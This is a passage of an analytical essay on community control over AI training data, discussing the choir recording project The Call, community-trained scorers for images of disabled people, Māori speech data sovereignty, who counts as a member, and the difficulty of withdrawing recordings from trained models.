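For *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) asked the choristers for their views. Ding was also the project's data steward, so people who ran the scheme were studying it themselves. They held online meetings about how the training worked, then sent out a survey that got more than 100 responses. The paper describes these as coming "from each of the 15 choirs", but the figure is presumably a total, because that many from each choir would mean over 1,500 people and the paper puts the number of singers in the hundreds.

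Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project training one. Ding and colleagues think this indicates that openness about how people use data can reduce distrust. It may equally indicate that the singers trusted two artists they had met. Anyone who objected to the artists' plans had also probably not come to the recording. Either way, the gap is a good argument against asking people for a single yes or no to "AI training".

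Many singers disliked hearing their performances called "data", and some found this "dehumanising", though others found the idea exciting. Over 92% wanted future users to credit their choir, but only 34% wanted individual credit.

The team then put 20 statements about possible users and uses to a vote on Polis, a website that sorts voters into groups by how they vote. Two of the three groups were wary of public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. About 80% of voters supported non-commercial sharing, provided that users credited the choirs and passed their work on under the same terms. But only 37 people voted, which is fewer than three per choir, or about one in eight singers if the choirs had 300 between them.

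The licence that Serpentine (2025) published follows these wishes fairly closely. It permits non-commercial artistic, educational, research and private use. Users must credit the recordings and may not pass them on or extract a soloist's recording. Anyone who publishes a model trained on the recordings must use a Creative Commons licence with the non-commercial terms that most voters favoured. The licence also binds users to a code of conduct, though the text has a placeholder where the code's web address should be.

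For any other purpose, including a commercial one, users apply to Serpentine, which may agree or refuse. The licence does not require it to ask the choirs, but a separate agreement with the singers also covers permitted uses and may limit what Serpentine can approve. The choirs influenced the rules that Serpentine applies. Serpentine also commissioned the work, and it might want wider use of the recordings than the singers do.

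### Whose singing is it?

The survey and the vote were about uses and credit. Herndon and Dryhurst, with their engineers, shaped how the models sounded, mainly through the songbook. According to Emergent, they wrote its songs with another AI model, trained on pieces from *The Sacred Harp*, an American book of religious songs. The compositions playing around the gallery also drew on the artists' own earlier music. "The data itself is what constrains the outputs of the model," Dryhurst told ArtReview. By that principle, the artists had the greatest influence because they chose everything the choirs recorded.

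A chorister could reply that choirs nearly always sing other people's music, and nobody thinks a performance of Handel's *Messiah* belongs only to Handel. A choir's way of singing belongs to the choir, including its vowels, its breathing and how the voices blend. A model can learn these things from any songbook. But this project combined recordings of fifteen choirs, so the resulting style may not belong to any of them.

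Someone could test how much the choirs and the songbook each influence the model by training two more models, one on other choirs singing the same songbook and one on these fifteen choirs singing their usual concert programmes. If listeners heard little difference when the choirs changed but a large difference when the music changed, the songbook would be the main influence on how the model sounds.

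Herndon answers instead that a voice is "inherently communal" because people learn to speak by imitating those around them. That is true of every singer, so it gives these choirs no special claim to the model. For now, the safest description is that the choirs supplied the voices and the artists supplied most of what the voices sing. "UK choirs" is also a broad name for fifteen groups that accepted an invitation, four of them in London.

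### Community scorers

Three disability organisations have tried defining what makes a good portrayal, a power that the choirs mostly lacked. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments, a Kenyan organisation of people of short stature, and an American organisation of people with dwarfism. A community scorer is a model that predicts how well a generated picture portrays a community, by that community's own standard.

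Each organisation first collected 400 photographs of its members, sorted them into themes such as education and employment, and described what mattered in each. For the Kenyan organisation for vision impairment, which represents more than 3,000 learners, this took three months and involved a workshop with 16 people and visits to schools where over 50 members helped produce or review photographs.

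The researchers then took 100 of each organisation's descriptions and had three image generators make a picture from each one. One person per organisation, the designated lead, rated these 300 pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers used 70% of the ratings to train a small model to score pictures, and the rest to choose its best version. This scorer takes as input a generated picture, the request that produced it and a short description of the community. It doesn't compare the picture with the community's photographs, which influence the scorer only through the descriptions and the lead's judgement.

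The researchers had good reasons for asking for one overall rating. In earlier versions of the task, the leads had to compare pictures and couldn't say whether a picture that made a disabled adult look childish was worse than one that left out the disability. A single rating also let the leads decide what mattered. The lead for vision impairment would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a blind learner with both hands on a braille device in a Kenyan classroom, even if the device looked slightly wrong. A test of accuracy might have ranked the same picture lower.

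To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new requests for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of pictures that a scorer and the lead put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing would give 0.

| Scorer | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
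|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between picture and text) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore (the same, judged by a larger model) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| The scorer's model before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.50 means that two rankings agree on the order of 75% of pairs, and 0.22 means they agree on 61%. Training on a few hundred ratings clearly helped, because the model was useless before it. It is less certain that the community scorers are better than LLaVAScore. They did better in all three cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons.

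The scorers were more useful as filters. Set to keep only pictures with a predicted rating of at least 4, they kept 69–90% of the pictures that the leads liked and 20–50% of those the leads disliked. The untrained model had kept at least 95% of all pictures. A person would still need to check the pictures that pass the filter, but it would save that person a lot of work.

The main limit is that one person, the lead, supplied both the training ratings and the test ratings. The results show how well a scorer predicts the lead's ratings, but nobody measured how well those ratings predict other members' ratings. When the lead for vision impairment rated some pictures again six months later, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the earlier ones (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The differences often came from faults the lead had missed the first time, such as a guide dog without the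 right equipment. The scorer's agreement with this lead was 0.24 on the same scale.

The researchers also removed most of the grossly offensive pictures, such as a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf, before the leads saw them. This spared the leads, but the scorers can't be relied on to catch such pictures. The scorers also don't check for variety, so a generator that produced the same well-liked classroom every time could pass the filter and still make the community look uniform.

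The organisations have only partial control over how the dataset and scorers are used. They decide who may download their photographs and on what terms. But the researchers asked them, in paid contracts, to make the finished dataset openly available, and no company has to use the scorers.

### Māori speech and Indigenous data sovereignty

Some communities build their own models. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, give the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that develops speech recognition for and by Māori people. They contrast such projects with ordinary speech models, in which unusual ways of speaking are "averaged out" and nobody consults the speakers. Communities without their own model sometimes have to adapt one made for another language, as speakers of the Native American language Lakota did in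 one project with a Czech synthetic voice.

Te Hiku Media licenses its data on the principle of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, which makes it a caretaker of the recordings and not their owner. The approach is part of a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures, including data that others collected. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the four CARE principles for governing such data: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

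Authority to control covers all four of the powers distinguished above, but those powers don't guarantee collective benefit. A community could define a model, restrict its uses and keep the right to withdraw while a company elsewhere made all the money from it.

These principles also depend on a group already having its own ways of deciding who may speak for it. A people that governs itself, or claims the right to, had these before anyone proposed a model. The fifteen choirs in The Call became a group only because Serpentine invited them, so the project had to create a way for them to decide things together. This is one reason a scheme that works for a Māori broadcaster may not work for the users of a website.

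But sovereignty can conflict with the wishes of individuals. Suppose a woman wants to sell recordings of her grandmother's stories to a technology company, and her people's council objects. A defender of collective rights can point out that the recordings contain a language and stories she shares with the rest of her people, and that a company could use them to imitate speakers who never agreed to it. The woman can answer that the storyteller was her own grandmother. The principles establish that the people has a claim, but the people still has to weigh that claim against hers.

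### Who belongs

Any scheme that gives power to "the community" needs a list of members. The Call began with an easy case, because choirs know who sings in them, and eleven of the fifteen choirs already belonged to an association of music groups, according to Making Music's *The Call*. The list grew at the closing event, which appears in Serpentine's film *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst*, where audience members could add their voices to the training data. Someone who sang for one evening in London could be in the same dataset as someone who has sung in Carnoustie for twenty years.

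This is easier to handle because the four powers can belong to different people. Anyone whose voice was recorded, including a visitor or a singer who has since left the choir, has a reason to want to be able to withdraw the recording. The choirs' current members could decide on future uses. Someone who joined after the recording would have a say in how others use the choir's name, but would have no recording to withdraw.

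This works less well for the cannery estate, which has no membership list. People who grew up there and moved away may care more about how a model portrays it than a tenant who arrived last month does. The residents' association could set a rule for who belongs and let people appeal. The rule would still be partly arbitrary, as it is for most electorates.

### One lead and three groups of voters

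Members can also disagree about who speaks for them. In the community scorers, the lead's rating counts as the community's own. The researchers defend this by distinguishing ratings that are evidence of what people think from ratings by someone with the authority to decide. If the lead has that authority, another member's disagreement doesn't make the rating wrong, just as a club treasurer's decision stands even if some members dislike it.

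But a club can vote its treasurer out, whereas consulting members before the ratings doesn't let them overrule the lead afterwards. The researchers call the lead the community's chosen representative, although by their own description the leads volunteered. Months of consultation still gave the leads a much better claim to speak for their communities than a stranger would have, and a better one than Lin and Wei could infer from votes on Reddit. The organisation could easily add a check by asking twenty members to rate fifty of the same pictures. If they mostly agreed with the lead, the scorer would have better support, and if they didn't, the organisation would know which pictures to discuss.

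A shared standard is hardest on members who don't fit it. The Kenyan organisation for vision impairment wants pictures of blind people studying and working, partly because many people think that educating blind children is pointless. All three organisations' descriptions include many people who do things "confidently" or "proudly". A blind man who lost his job and has spent three years looking for another might find that a filter built on this standard removes pictures of lives like his. The organisation can reasonably answer that the public already sees plenty of pitiable blind people. He could still ask it to make lives like his one of its themes, and to have some other members judge how well the pictures show them.

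The choirs had a similar problem, because a single licence can't satisfy both cautious and permissive voters. The recordings are separate, so each choir could have chosen its own terms. But developers would then have had fewer recordings under any one set of terms, and a cautious choir could still have contained permissive singers. On other questions, such as credit, nobody needs to lose. If a third of the singers want individual credit and nearly all want credit for their choir, users can name the choir and the singers who asked to be named.

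A reasonable rule is to let individuals decide how material that identifies them is used, and let the group vote on the use of what they made together. The Call partly follows this rule. Soloists can have the intermediary exercise their rights under data protection law, while the terms for everyone else's recordings are collective. The rule fails when the same material identifies an individual and was made by the group, as is usually the case in a choir.

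### Being asked late

A sceptic could say that all this participation is for show. The instructions for the choristers' survey stated that the recordings would train a model whose voice would be part of an exhibition. Nobody asked the singers whether there should be a model, or what it should sing. Engelmann and Susser had the same worry about companies that consult the groups they portray.

The objection goes too far if it implies that every limited choice is a sham. Singers who join a choir, for example, accept that the conductor picks the music. A low turnout doesn't prove much either, since some of the people who didn't vote may have been content to leave the decision to others.

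A better test is whether taking part can produce a result that the organisers dislike. The choirs' votes helped shape a licence that restricts commercial use, which hinders anyone hoping to sell the model. But Serpentine can lift that restriction itself, case by case. The scheme would pass this test more clearly if the licence required the choirs' consent for commercial uses and if Serpentine published each request and its answer.

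### Taking one voice out

Withdrawal is the hardest of the four powers to provide. With a simple average, it is easy to remove one person's contribution. If n people contributed to an average m and a person whose value was x leaves, the new average is (n·m − x)/(n − 1). A neural network has no such formula. Each training step starts from the numbers that earlier steps produced, so one person's recording affects everything the network learns afterwards. The dependable way to remove that effect is to retrain the network without the recording. Quicker methods adjust the finished network, but it is difficult to check that they have removed the whole effect.

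A choir makes this harder still. If a soloist wants to leave the dataset, deleting the recording from her own microphone isn't enough, because the room microphones also picked her up along with everyone else. To remove her completely, the data steward might have to delete her choir's whole contribution, which is about 32 of the 483 recordings if the choirs recorded equal numbers. Honoring her right to leave would then also remove the other singers, even though they wanted to stay.

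When the licence ends, users must delete the recordings, but it doesn't mention deleting models they have already trained. Anyone who published a model had to use a Creative Commons licence, which nobody can revoke for people who follow its terms. The conditions that most voters wanted therefore make it harder for anyone to leave later.

Developers can plan for withdrawals. They could train a separate model for each choir and combine the outputs, so that they could remove a choir by deleting its model, though the outputs might blend less well. They could also retrain once a year and leave out everyone who had asked to go. At the least, they should tell people before the recording which of these they will do. A gallery usually can't keep a promise that people can withdraw at any time, but it can keep a promise to leave them out of the next version.

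People who refuse before the training, like those who never want their writing in a dataset, avoid the problem entirely. Those who change their minds later may want their voice removed from the model, which may be impossible. They may also want the model to stop singing in their name, which requires no change to the model. The choirs could announce tomorrow that it no longer sings for them, and that would be true at once. Most people who find the model online would never see the announcement, so the licence should oblige anyone who publishes the model to display it.
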